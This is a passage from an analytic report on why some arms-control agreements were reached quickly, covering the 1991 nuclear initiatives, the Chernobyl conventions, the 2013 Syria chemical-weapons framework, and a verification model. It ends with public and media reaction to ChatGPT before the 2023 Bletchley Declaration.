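Gorbachev took a similar step in August 1985, when he halted Soviet nuclear testing, but the United States did not match it. He extended the halt several times, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months it lasted. He ended it after a US test in February 1987.

Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the American refusal. Reagan's officials remembered that the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium in 1961, and they distrusted any halt without verification. Gorbachev's letter reached Reagan only a day before Soviet media announced the plan, which made it look like propaganda. The Americans, in turn, hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, partly to announce it before Gorbachev's plan became public. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

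The most important reason was probably that the two countries were at different stages of weapons development. The United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981 and needed to keep testing, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. He also refused to trade away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme. A Soviet paper written for the Reykjavik summit suggests that Moscow did hope a test ban would hold back American work on space weapons.

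By the earlier calculation, the United States would have given up a great deal by stopping tests in 1985, whatever the Soviets did. By 1991 both countries had largely finished their modernisation programmes, and neither had to give up much that it still wanted. Relations were also far better, and Bush had known Gorbachev for six years. Bidgood and Revill do not settle which difference mattered most, and there are too few cases to separate their effects reliably.

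Their third case, Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969, also fits the pattern. His advisers saw little military value in the weapons, since the United States had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal, so Nixon could give them up without a Soviet promise in return. The Soviet Union later stopped insisting on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and the two governments joined a convention banning biological weapons less than two and a half years after his announcement. The Americans destroyed their stocks openly and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted facility. Even so, a Russian scholar later said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever proof the United States offered.

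A step that a rival does not match at first can still have later effects. Gorbachev's moratorium helped to revive talks on testing, and in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held a joint experiment to measure each other's explosions. His new one-year halt of October 1991 prompted members of Congress to propose an American one, which became law a year later. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea that December.

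Bidgood and Revill recommend that a state tell its rival privately before announcing a step, and that it choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They doubt that nuclear-armed states would match one another's cuts now, because these states are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them.

### Results and compliance

The first effects came within a day, on 28 September, when crews at all 11 American strategic bomber bases moved their aircraft away from the alert areas. The United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in more than 30 years.

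The warheads took much longer to destroy. Chernyaev (1991), in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*, reproduces a paper that Gorbachev gave Bush on 29 October. According to the paper, the Soviet navy would need eight or nine months to bring its tactical weapons ashore. The Soviet Union planned to finish destroying them by 1995, air-defence warheads by 1996, nuclear mines by 1998, and artillery shells and short-range missile warheads by 2000, nine years after the promises were made.

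Between December 1990 and December 1994, the American stockpile fell by almost half, from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, a shorter account for the Toda Peace Institute, Koch (2018) considers the initiatives largely responsible for the most sweeping nuclear reductions in history. This may give them too much credit for the American decline. The 2,100 ground-launched warheads account for only about a fifth of it, so the rest must have come from naval, air-delivered and strategic weapons. The count also starts nine months before Bush's speech.

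Nobody can give an equally firm figure for the Soviet and Russian cuts because the initiatives included no inspections or agreed method of checking. Satellite images can show a missile base or a submarine, but not how many artillery shells are in a bunker. The two governments exchanged progress reports at first, but the Russian reports became less informative and then stopped. The CIA questioned in November 1991 whether Gorbachev could carry out his promises, and American officials had serious doubts about Russian compliance within a year or two.

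The two sides had also never defined their terms. Gorbachev promised to move weapons to "central storage", and many American observers took this to mean a few sites far from operational bases. In practice it seems to have meant only that a separate directorate of the defence ministry took charge of the warheads, wherever they were. Treaty negotiators would probably have asked where the storage sites were. Without a definition, each government could defend its own view of whether Russia had kept the promise.

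The legal status of the promises is also disputed. Koch reports that both governments treated them as firm political commitments in 1991 and 1992, and that the United States still did so in 2018. By then several Russian officials had denied that the initiatives created any continuing obligation. Many Russians reportedly saw them as a reminder of a time when their country was weak.

All the American officials Koch interviewed considered the initiatives a success. They had been willing to make the cuts alone, so even partial Russian compliance was a gain. This is a fair judgement of their decision in 1991, but it does not help governments that now want to know how many tactical weapons Russia has. When the US Senate approved a new treaty on strategic weapons in December 2010, it required the president to seek negotiated, verifiable limits on tactical ones.

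The initiatives also led to more formal measures. Bush's proposal on missiles with several warheads became START II, which the two countries signed in January 1993. Negotiators finished it quickly by reusing much of the first START treaty, including its verification rules, but it never entered into force. In December 1991 Bush signed the law creating the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped the former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their weapons.

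### Explanations for Bush's decision

In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early (2008) tested five theories against the record. They argue that the United States took significant risks in launching the initiatives and that prospect theory best explains the decision. According to this psychological theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and accept more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

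Some of the evidence fits prospect theory. Bush faced the possible loss of two Soviet leaders he could work with and of central Soviet control over thousands of warheads. Scowcroft recalled that he also didn't want to be forced to act by Congress, the budget or the Pentagon. But in his speech Bush described "an unparalleled opportunity", and the theory predicts that people who see themselves as gaining will be cautious. The explanation therefore depends on whether Bush was thinking mainly about what he could lose, which is hard to establish from memoirs and speeches.

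The simplest rival is expected utility theory, which holds that a decision-maker weighs costs and benefits by their probability, without giving losses extra weight. It explains the initiatives well if the risks were small, and Koch's evidence suggests that they were. The review of the war plan had found a large surplus of weapons, the navy wanted to get rid of many of its own, and Bush kept a reserve in storage. Fuhrmann and Early's case is stronger if the main risks were political, such as alarming allies or giving up bargaining chips just before a hostile government took power in Moscow.

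Realists explain policy mainly by power and threats, and neorealists by the distribution of power among states. These theories do little to explain why Bush acted in September 1991. Soviet decline clearly made the cuts safer, but a government that cared only about relative power could also have waited for its rival to grow weaker.

The bureaucratic politics model treats policy as the outcome of bargaining among agencies. It explains Cheney's compromise on naval weapons better than it explains the package as a whole. In the spring Cheney and the service chiefs had blocked Powell's plan for nuclear artillery. In September, after the coup and a direct request from the president, they accepted a much larger plan within days. Koch found that everyone involved understood that "No" was not an option. Powell's earlier defeat is the best evidence that Bush's leadership mattered, although the coup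 had also changed what his advisers were willing to accept.

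## Agreements after Chernobyl in 1986 and the Ghouta gas attack in 2013

After the Chernobyl accident and the Ghouta gas attack, governments moved quickly by reusing texts they already had, whereas Bush and Gorbachev had saved time in 1991 by doing without a common text. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 led to two conventions within five months, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries they affect. On 21 August 2013 a poison gas attack struck Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus. Twenty-four days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

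### From Chernobyl to the two conventions

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about Chernobyl. Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Other governments were angry about the silence as well as the radiation, so a duty to report nuclear accidents was an obvious remedy.

Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, had been working on that remedy for years. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the agency had a plan for arranging help after radiation accidents from 1959 and circulated model agreements in 1967. The United States made a proposal on notification and assistance in 1981, but governments were not ready for binding conventions, so the agency published voluntary guidelines instead.

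The first set, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), covered who directs foreign helpers, who pays them and who is liable for damage. The second was the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had worked on it in May 1984. The notification convention took over much of its content.

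| Subject | Guidelines of 1985 | Notification convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice for agreements between neighbours | Binding on every party |
| Releases to report | Those that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same wording, for listed facilities and activities |
| Practical trigger | An alert at a plant whose emergency planning zone crosses the border | None |
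| Contents of a report | Seven items | Eight items, including the cause of the accident |
| Advance planning | Joint plans, tested in exercises | Optional further agreements |

Australia proposed negotiating both conventions in early May. On 14 May Gorbachev called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power, and a week later the agency's Board of Governors ordered that the conventions be drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They started from drafts by the agency's staff and finished in just under four weeks, although Watanabe says five. The agency's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, 153 days after the accident and about five years after the American proposal of 1981.

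Each convention was to take effect 30 days after three states had consented to be bound. A state could consent by signing, unless it made its signature subject to ratification. The notification convention therefore took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Argentina's expert worried that three states was too few, but the low threshold avoided a long delay like that of the comprehensive test ban, which is still not in force because it requires ratification by certain named countries.

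### What a government must report

The duty to notify applies when an accident meets three conditions. It must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. It must release radioactive material or be likely to do so. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state.

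A government in this position must "forthwith" report what happened, when and where to the IAEA and to the countries that the release may physically affect. It must then promptly send them whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, its own radiation measurements and the steps it is taking to protect people. It must also keep this information up to date.

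The convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance". The Dutch expert pointed out that the state where the accident happens judges, at least at first, both what is significant and whether another country is likely to suffer. Switzerland's expert added that European governments had interpreted the same radiation standards very differently after Chernobyl. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a more objective trigger, under which a government would have to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some delegations objected that this went beyond the experts' mandate, and the proposal failed.

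The practical trigger in the 1985 guidelines could not have filled the gap, because it applied to plants near a border and fallout from Chernobyl had reached Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The drafters needed a new threshold for distant countries but did not agree on one. The chairman of the Vienna meeting, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, called standard terms and measurements a high priority for later work. The missing threshold is the clearest drawback of the short drafting time, because the question was partly technical and experts might have narrowed it with a few more months. The US–China incident channel of 2026 has a similar gap.

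The assistance convention was easier to accept because it does not require any country to send help. A country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. Luxembourg's expert still said his government was unlikely to sign, because a state that had caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them.

### Military reactors and nuclear weapons

The hardest dispute in Vienna was over military accidents. The convention's list of what it covers begins with "any nuclear reactor" wherever it is, which includes reactors on submarines and at weapons plants, but the list leaves out nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. India, France, Iran and several other countries wanted to cover every nuclear accident.

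The United States cited national security and argued that accidents with weapons were too small a hazard to justify detailed duties. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report. This was a good answer to the argument about risk, but not to the American worry about secrecy.

Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. On the last day, van Gorkom obtained agreement on a one-sentence article under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily. France's expert regretted the narrow scope but said that a state could withhold information to protect its national security.

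Both sides compromised to agree on a text. The American expert said it would be irresponsible to block conventions that the public urgently wanted. Spain's expert joined the consensus because of the nuclear powers' statements, and Iran's expert hoped that the convention would be a first step towards covering every accident. But the American concession was small, since any government could already choose to report a weapons accident. As in 1963, the negotiators finished on time by leaving the most sensitive military activity out of the binding rules.

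### How the duty has worked

The convention took effect before the IAEA was fully prepared to run it. Its emergency response system formally began operating only on 18 January 1989, more than two years later (IAEA, 1990). The convention has since grown to 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

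Japan informed the IAEA of the emergency at the Fukushima nuclear plant on the day it began in March 2011, but an earthquake and tsunami had already drawn the world's attention to Japan. A harder test of the convention came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government reported one. The levels measured in Europe were too low to endanger health, and the convention does not define the threshold for reporting, so even a government that knew of an accident could have argued that it did not have to report it. This makes it hard to say whether any government broke the rule.

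### From Ghouta to the Geneva framework

Syria was in its third year of civil war when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. UN investigators concluded that chemical weapons had been used "on a relatively large scale", but they had no mandate to say who used them. The United States blamed the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, while Russia blamed the rebels.

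President Barack Obama had warned Assad in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He now threatened air strikes, and on 31 August he asked Congress to approve them. On 9 September a reporter asked the secretary of state, John Kerry, what Assad could do to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad would not do so and that it could not be done. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day, and Syria soon accepted it.

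The plan was less improvised than this exchange suggests. Obama and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had discussed Syria's chemical weapons a few days earlier at a summit in St Petersburg. The OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), which contains the agreement, refers to a "universal matrix" that the two countries' National Security Councils had developed in consultations. Kerry and Lavrov based their working plan on this matrix. They also shared an estimate of what Syria possessed, which they could otherwise easily have disputed.

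Kerry and Lavrov finished their framework in Geneva on 14 September after three days of talks, according to RFE/RL. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that oversees the worldwide ban on these weapons, turned it into detailed orders. The OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set the last two deadlines in the following timetable.

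| Date in 2013 | Step | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Syria announces that it will apply the chemical weapons ban | 22 |
| 14 September | Kerry and Lavrov agree on the framework, and Syria joins the ban | 24 |
| 19 September | Syria submits details of its weapons and sites | 29 |
| 27 September | The OPCW issues its orders, and the Security Council adopts Resolution 2118 | 37 |
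| 1 October | Latest date for inspections to begin | 41 |
| 1 November | Deadline for destroying production equipment | 72 |

All remaining weapons material and equipment had to be eliminated by mid-2014. The UN Security Council (2013) welcomed the framework and the OPCW's decision in Resolution 2118, which made Syria's compliance binding.

### The threat and the inspectorate

Obama said that the plan had emerged "only with a credible threat of U.S. military action", and that American forces would stay in the region to keep up the pressure. He had an interest in saying so, but the record supports him. OPCW members had expressed deep concern about reports of chemical weapons in Syria in March and April 2013, but Assad joined the ban only after Obama's threat, within about three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013)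 argued that the weapons had become a liability that Assad could no longer use, and that he could avoid an attack only by giving them up.

This explanation is complicated by the fact that the strikes were far from certain. The British parliament had voted against taking part, and Congress might well have refused too. But for Assad, even a moderate chance of an attack could outweigh the value of weapons that he could hardly use again without provoking one. Russia also wanted to protect its ally, and could do so by offering Washington something better than a doubtful vote. On the legal side, Common Dreams (2013) cited the view of Howard Friel and Noam Chomsky that the American threats were themselves illegal.

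The threat explains why Assad agreed. The details could follow in two weeks because Kerry and Lavrov relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had spent more than a decade negotiating before it opened for signature in 1993. The convention already defined chemical weapons, set out what members must declare, and allowed the OPCW to decide how a country that joined late should destroy its stocks. Syria agreed to apply it immediately, a month before it formally took effect there. The OPCW already employed trained inspectors and could rehire others who had recently left.

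The Syrian orders went far beyond anything the experts had written in Vienna in 1986. They gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right" to visit any site in Syria, including places that other governments named. The notification convention created no inspection rights and relied on each government to report its own accidents. Governments accepted that duty quickly because it was a light burden and took away none of their weapons. Assad was giving up an arsenal in the middle of a war, and he agreed only when he thought keeping it might be worse for him.

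Few states could be coerced in this way. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, and the United States could not safely have threatened him into changing his mind. Disarmament also does not always require coercion. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev gave up thousands of warheads that they no longer wanted. The OPCW also limited the use of this case as a model by declaring that its decision created no precedent.

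### Removal, undeclared stocks and further attacks

At first the plan worked well. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, and by the end of the month Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use. It then missed several interim deadlines for moving chemicals to the coast. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, a week before the final deadline. The head of the OPCW had estimated 1,000 tonnes in January 2013, according to bpb, the German federal agency for civic education. Destroying all the chemicals abroad took until January 2016.

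The figure covers only what Syria declared. OPCW inspectors later found gaps in the declaration and traces of nerve agents that Syria had not listed, and the government amended the declaration many times. Attacks with chlorine began in the spring of 2014. Chlorine has industrial uses, so Syria did not have to give it up, although using it as a weapon breaks the convention. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but the government denied it. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

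Weak enforcement explains these failures better than haste does. Even after a longer negotiation, inspectors would have depended on Syria's own list, at least at the start, and they could not have searched the whole country during a war. The 2013 framework called for the Security Council to impose measures if Syria broke its promises, but this required a new vote, which Russia could veto. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. The United States bombed a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, without the Council's approval.

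Even so, the 2013 plan removed far more chemical agent than air strikes could safely have destroyed, because bombing the stores might have released their contents.

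## Which conditions the fast agreements shared

The table below compares the 1986 accident conventions and the 2013 Syria framework with the hotline, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1991 initiatives. The counts for the two 1963 agreements start at the end of the missile crisis. The count for 1991 runs from the collapse of the coup to Bush's speech, and Gorbachev replied eight days later.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Accident conventions, 1986 | Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Syria framework, 2013 |
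|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from shock to signature | 235 days | 281 days | 153 days | 37 days | 24 days |
| Time from first proposal to signature | 14 months | About four years | About five years | Almost 15 months, for nuclear artillery | 5 days |
| Who perceived the danger | Both leaders | Both leaders | Governments across Europe and beyond | American officials, perhaps Soviet ones | Both governments, which blamed different sides |
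| Prepared text | Outline proposals | Western draft of August 1962 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | None, but earlier plans for many parts | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Deciding group | Two delegations and their capitals | Three small delegations and their leaders | Experts from 62 countries | Bush and a few advisers, then Gorbachev | Kerry, Lavrov and their delegations |
| What outsiders could check | Nothing to check, since operators tested the line | Most tests above ground | Fallout, but not its cause | Bombers and missile bases, but not small warheads | Little, so inspectors went in |
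| Military cost | None | Moderate, since underground tests continued | None | Low, since few commanders wanted the weapons | High for Syria, none for the other two |
| Ratification | None | By three states, including a Senate vote | Consent of three states | None | None, since Syria joined an existing treaty |

The two measures of speed rank the agreements differently. The accident conventions were third fastest by time from shock to signature and slowest by time from first proposal. Only the Syria framework was very fast by both, but its five days are counted from Lavrov's public proposal and exclude the twenty years that the Chemical Weapons Convention had already existed.

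### Shared alarm and prepared texts

A shared sense of danger was neither necessary for a fast agreement nor enough to produce one. In 1991 American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet warheads, but Bidgood and Revill find it unclear whether the same worry influenced Moscow's response. In 2013 the United States and Russia disagreed about who had fired the rockets. In both cases each government had its own reason for wanting an agreement, and that was enough. After the missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev did fear the same war, but their talks on a comprehensive test ban still failed.

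Prepared texts have a better record. All four negotiated agreements drew on earlier proposals, and the hotline, which had the least preparation, was also the simplest. Bush did not need a prepared text in 1991 because he acted unilaterally, and his officials had already studied many of the cuts. Preparation therefore seems nearly necessary for negotiating a complicated agreement quickly, but it is not sufficient. In August 1962 the West presented comprehensive and partial test ban drafts on the same day, and only the partial one became a treaty.

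### Small groups and ratification

A small group of decision-makers was not necessary either, since experts from 62 countries finished two conventions in under four weeks. It was also not sufficient, because Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained in private letters in December 1962 over how many inspections to allow and, like their delegations, could not agree.

Small groups helped most when someone inside the government had a reason to object. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Partial Test Ban Treaty only after Harriman had finished it, and Cheney's civilian staff saw the 1991 package only after Powell had approved it. The size of the meeting mattered less in Vienna in 1986, because the armed services no longer had a reason to object once the experts had made reports on weapons accidents voluntary.

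The 1963 treaty needed ratification and still took effect 66 days after Rusk signed it. But to get it through the Senate, Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs a continuing programme of underground tests. Bush avoided that kind of bargain in 1991, but the result was a set of promises that some Russian officials now say never bound them. Ratification affects whether an agreement takes effect and lasts more than it affects how quickly governments can sign it.

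### Checking without inspectors

Being verifiable from outside a country looks like a strong candidate for a shared condition, because the 1963 treaty did not ban the tests that were hardest to identify from a distance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the trouble with inspections, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. A state will accept limits only if it has a good chance of catching a rival that cheats. But inspectors who can catch a cheat may also learn where the rival's forces are weak, which would help in a war.

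Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. The cheater pays a cost k to try. It gains G if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished, and the most it can lose when the deal ends is S. With δ as the weight it gives to the next period, a deal can hold without inspectors if

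δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from ending the deal, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose G is five times S, and ignore k and δ. The watching state must then be able to detect about 44 percent of attempts if the weapon has a 10 percent chance of being ready in each period, but only about 8 percent if that chance is 2 percent. Weapons that take a long time to build are therefore much easier to limit.

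This minimum value of τ is the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, above which the watching state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The model allows three outcomes:

- If a state's own intelligence already meets the minimum, the rivals can make a "closed" deal, without inspectors.
- If it does not, but some level of inspection lies between the minimum and the maximum, they can make an "open" deal.
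- If the minimum is higher than the maximum, they can make no deal at all.

The great powers agreed to limit battleships at the Washington conference of 1921–22 without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. The powers could not do the same for aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Checking the factories would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

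The Washington conference was also quick. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes presented his plan on 12 November 1921, and the five naval powers signed a treaty 86 days later, on 6 February 1922.

However, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, show that a closed deal can also be slow. They opened in November 1969 and ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement capped the number of launchers for those missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and missile submarines by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The talks still took two and a half years, largely because the two sides disagreed about what to limit. The Soviet Union wanted to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach its territory, and the United States refused to limit defences without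 also limiting offensive missiles.

According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the economist Thomas Schelling identified the underlying problem, which is that two rivals may both gain from an agreement but each wants the best terms for itself. Satellites settled the argument over inspectors, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. Domestic politics probably added to the delay. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have had to serve several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. Maurer is explaining why agreements succeed, not how quickly they are reached, but terms that satisfy three groups are likely to take longer to find than terms that satisfy one.

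Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with an American proposal of 1964 to freeze both sides' strategic forces. The freeze would have required inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked. Satellites later improved enough to make an agreement possible without inspections. This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, because a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union well behind in missile numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, so it might have been readier to accept a cap even without better satellites.

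The 1991 initiatives, which had no inspections, show that good monitoring is not always necessary. This fits the model if the temptation to cheat was small. When weapons are worth so little to their owner that δλG is less than k, the right side of the inequality is negative, and a deal holds even if τ is zero. Bush's officials, who were willing to make the cuts alone, reasoned in much the same way.

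Inspections tend to slow negotiations. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. In the second round, American experts devised a sensor for the gate of one Soviet missile plant. It could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that verification still delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled its other terms.

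Syria is harder to fit into this account. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because they wanted to search his palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Assad had similar reasons to be afraid in 2013, yet he admitted inspectors within six weeks of the attack on Ghouta. Air strikes were a more urgent threat to him than exposure. The OPCW may also have helped. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party can reduce the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied. Assad also limited his exposure by leaving part of his programme out of the declaration.

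### Political change as an opening

None of these conditions explains why a rival that has refused for years suddenly agrees. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman looks for the answer in domestic politics, using a dataset of agreements between adversaries and case studies that include the INF Treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a change of leader or a period of unrest makes a state's future behaviour uncertain. A rival that used to rely on informal understandings then protects itself with a lightly monitored agreement, while one that used to expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

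The 1991 case fits the general idea well. Bush acted because the coup had made the Soviet future uncertain, and he wanted commitments from Gorbachev while Gorbachev could still give them. It is less clear which kind of rival the United States was. It had long expected Soviet deception and had just signed START, a heavily verified treaty, but it chose measures with no agreed verification. Vaynman's intensive path would have taken too long.

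The 1963 agreements did not follow a recent change of leadership, since Kennedy had been in office since January 1961 and Khrushchev remained in power until October 1964. Political change is also not enough to produce an agreement. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and in that time the superpowers agreed on little more than an upgrade to the hotline. The arrival of a leader who wants an agreement, as Gorbachev did, seems to matter more than political uncertainty itself.

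### The selection problem

A serious weakness of all these comparisons is that they cannot show how often shocks lead to agreements, because the table includes the five agreements on the basis that governments concluded them quickly after a shock. To measure how often this happens, a researcher would have to list crises without knowing their outcomes, count the agreements that followed, and compare the result with quieter periods.

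In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, Bidgood (2024) examines the United States and the Soviet Union and finds that the belief that crises cause arms control is "not supported empirically". What leaders learn from a crisis depends on what they believed before it, so a new crisis could make arms control harder. She concludes that electing leaders who already value arms control would do more to revive it than waiting for leaders to learn its value from a crisis.

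Her conclusion fits the record from 1973 to 1983, when several dangerous episodes produced no clear result. But it concerns whether crises generally promote arms control, and a crisis could still speed up a particular agreement that both governments were already considering, as the missile crisis probably did.

An agreement can be reached quickly without a sudden crisis. None preceded the Washington conference or SALT I, yet the Washington treaty went from proposal to signature faster than every agreement in the table except the Syria framework.

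With only five cases in the table, it is hard to separate the effects of the six conditions it lists besides the two measures of speed. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. Two of the cases also share the same crisis and the same leaders. The conditions tend to occur together as well. An agreement that requires the armed forces to give up nothing attracts few objections, so a small group can settle it and a president may not need the Senate's approval. The hotline agreement had all these advantages, so nobody can say how quickly it would have been reached if one had been missing.

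### Whether fast agreements are shallow

Sceptics can offer the simpler explanation that some agreements are fast because they require very little. The hotline limited no weapons, and Miller calls it a "relatively simple and straightforward step", although he thinks its benefits were substantial. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let the superpowers keep developing weapons through underground tests. The accident conventions made it voluntary to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

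The 1991 cuts are the hardest case for this view, because an agreement that removes thousands of warheads is not shallow in any ordinary sense. Fuhrmann and Early find that the cuts led to the largest reductions in the American and Soviet arsenals up to that time.

But an agreement with large cuts can still be shallow, because its depth depends on how much it changes what governments would have done anyway. Both governments were already moving toward cuts. According to Bidgood and Revill, NATO had reduced its shorter-range nuclear weapons by more than a third during the 1980s, and Bush had already cancelled some of the planned replacements. Some of the cuts would probably have come within a few years, though perhaps without a Soviet response.

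Bush's speech of 27 September allows a closer test, because it dealt with two kinds of weapon under the same leaders and after the same crisis. Bush gave up nuclear artillery and short-range missiles immediately. He proposed an agreement on land-based missiles with several warheads, which both countries still valued. START II was signed fifteen months later but never entered into force. START, which limited weapons both sides wanted to keep, had taken almost ten years to negotiate.

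The sceptical view is therefore mostly right that governments sacrifice little in fast agreements, but wrong that such agreements must be small, because governments can quickly give up a great deal that they no longer want. Syria is the exception, because Assad surrendered weapons he valued.

Governments also saved time by setting aside the most difficult issue, whether that was underground tests, accidents with nuclear weapons, inspections or the blame for Ghouta. They seldom settled these issues soon afterwards. The ban on underground tests is still not in force, and no treaty limits American or Russian tactical nuclear weapons.

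## From ChatGPT to the AI declarations of 2023

The first international agreements on the dangers of advanced AI followed the release of ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and let anyone try it for free. Eleven months later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. This political declaration acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, but it set no limits.

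### A display of capability

By Birkland's definition, a focusing event must do harm or reveal possible harm. ChatGPT appeared suddenly, and governments learned of it at the same time as everyone else, but it had caused no disaster. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) use the term more loosely in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, counting staged events such as product launches, which can draw attention to what a technology might do. They think ChatGPT attracted much more comment than earlier image generators partly because more jobs involve writing than making pictures.

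Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted in its first two months. Users with programming or mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and to be more positive, while those who wrote for a living tended to join later and to be more sceptical. The discussion became more critical over time, mainly because sceptics joined it and not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

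This made ChatGPT a weak basis for an agreement. Unlike Chernobyl, ChatGPT's release suggested no obvious remedy, because people first had to agree on what the danger was.

News coverage of AI increased after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted a monthly average of 132 articles on AI in its sample of news sites before the release and 842 after it. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found 748 headlines on ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, but attributes part of the rise to further launches. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine that February, and Google released a rival chatbot in March. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August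 2023.

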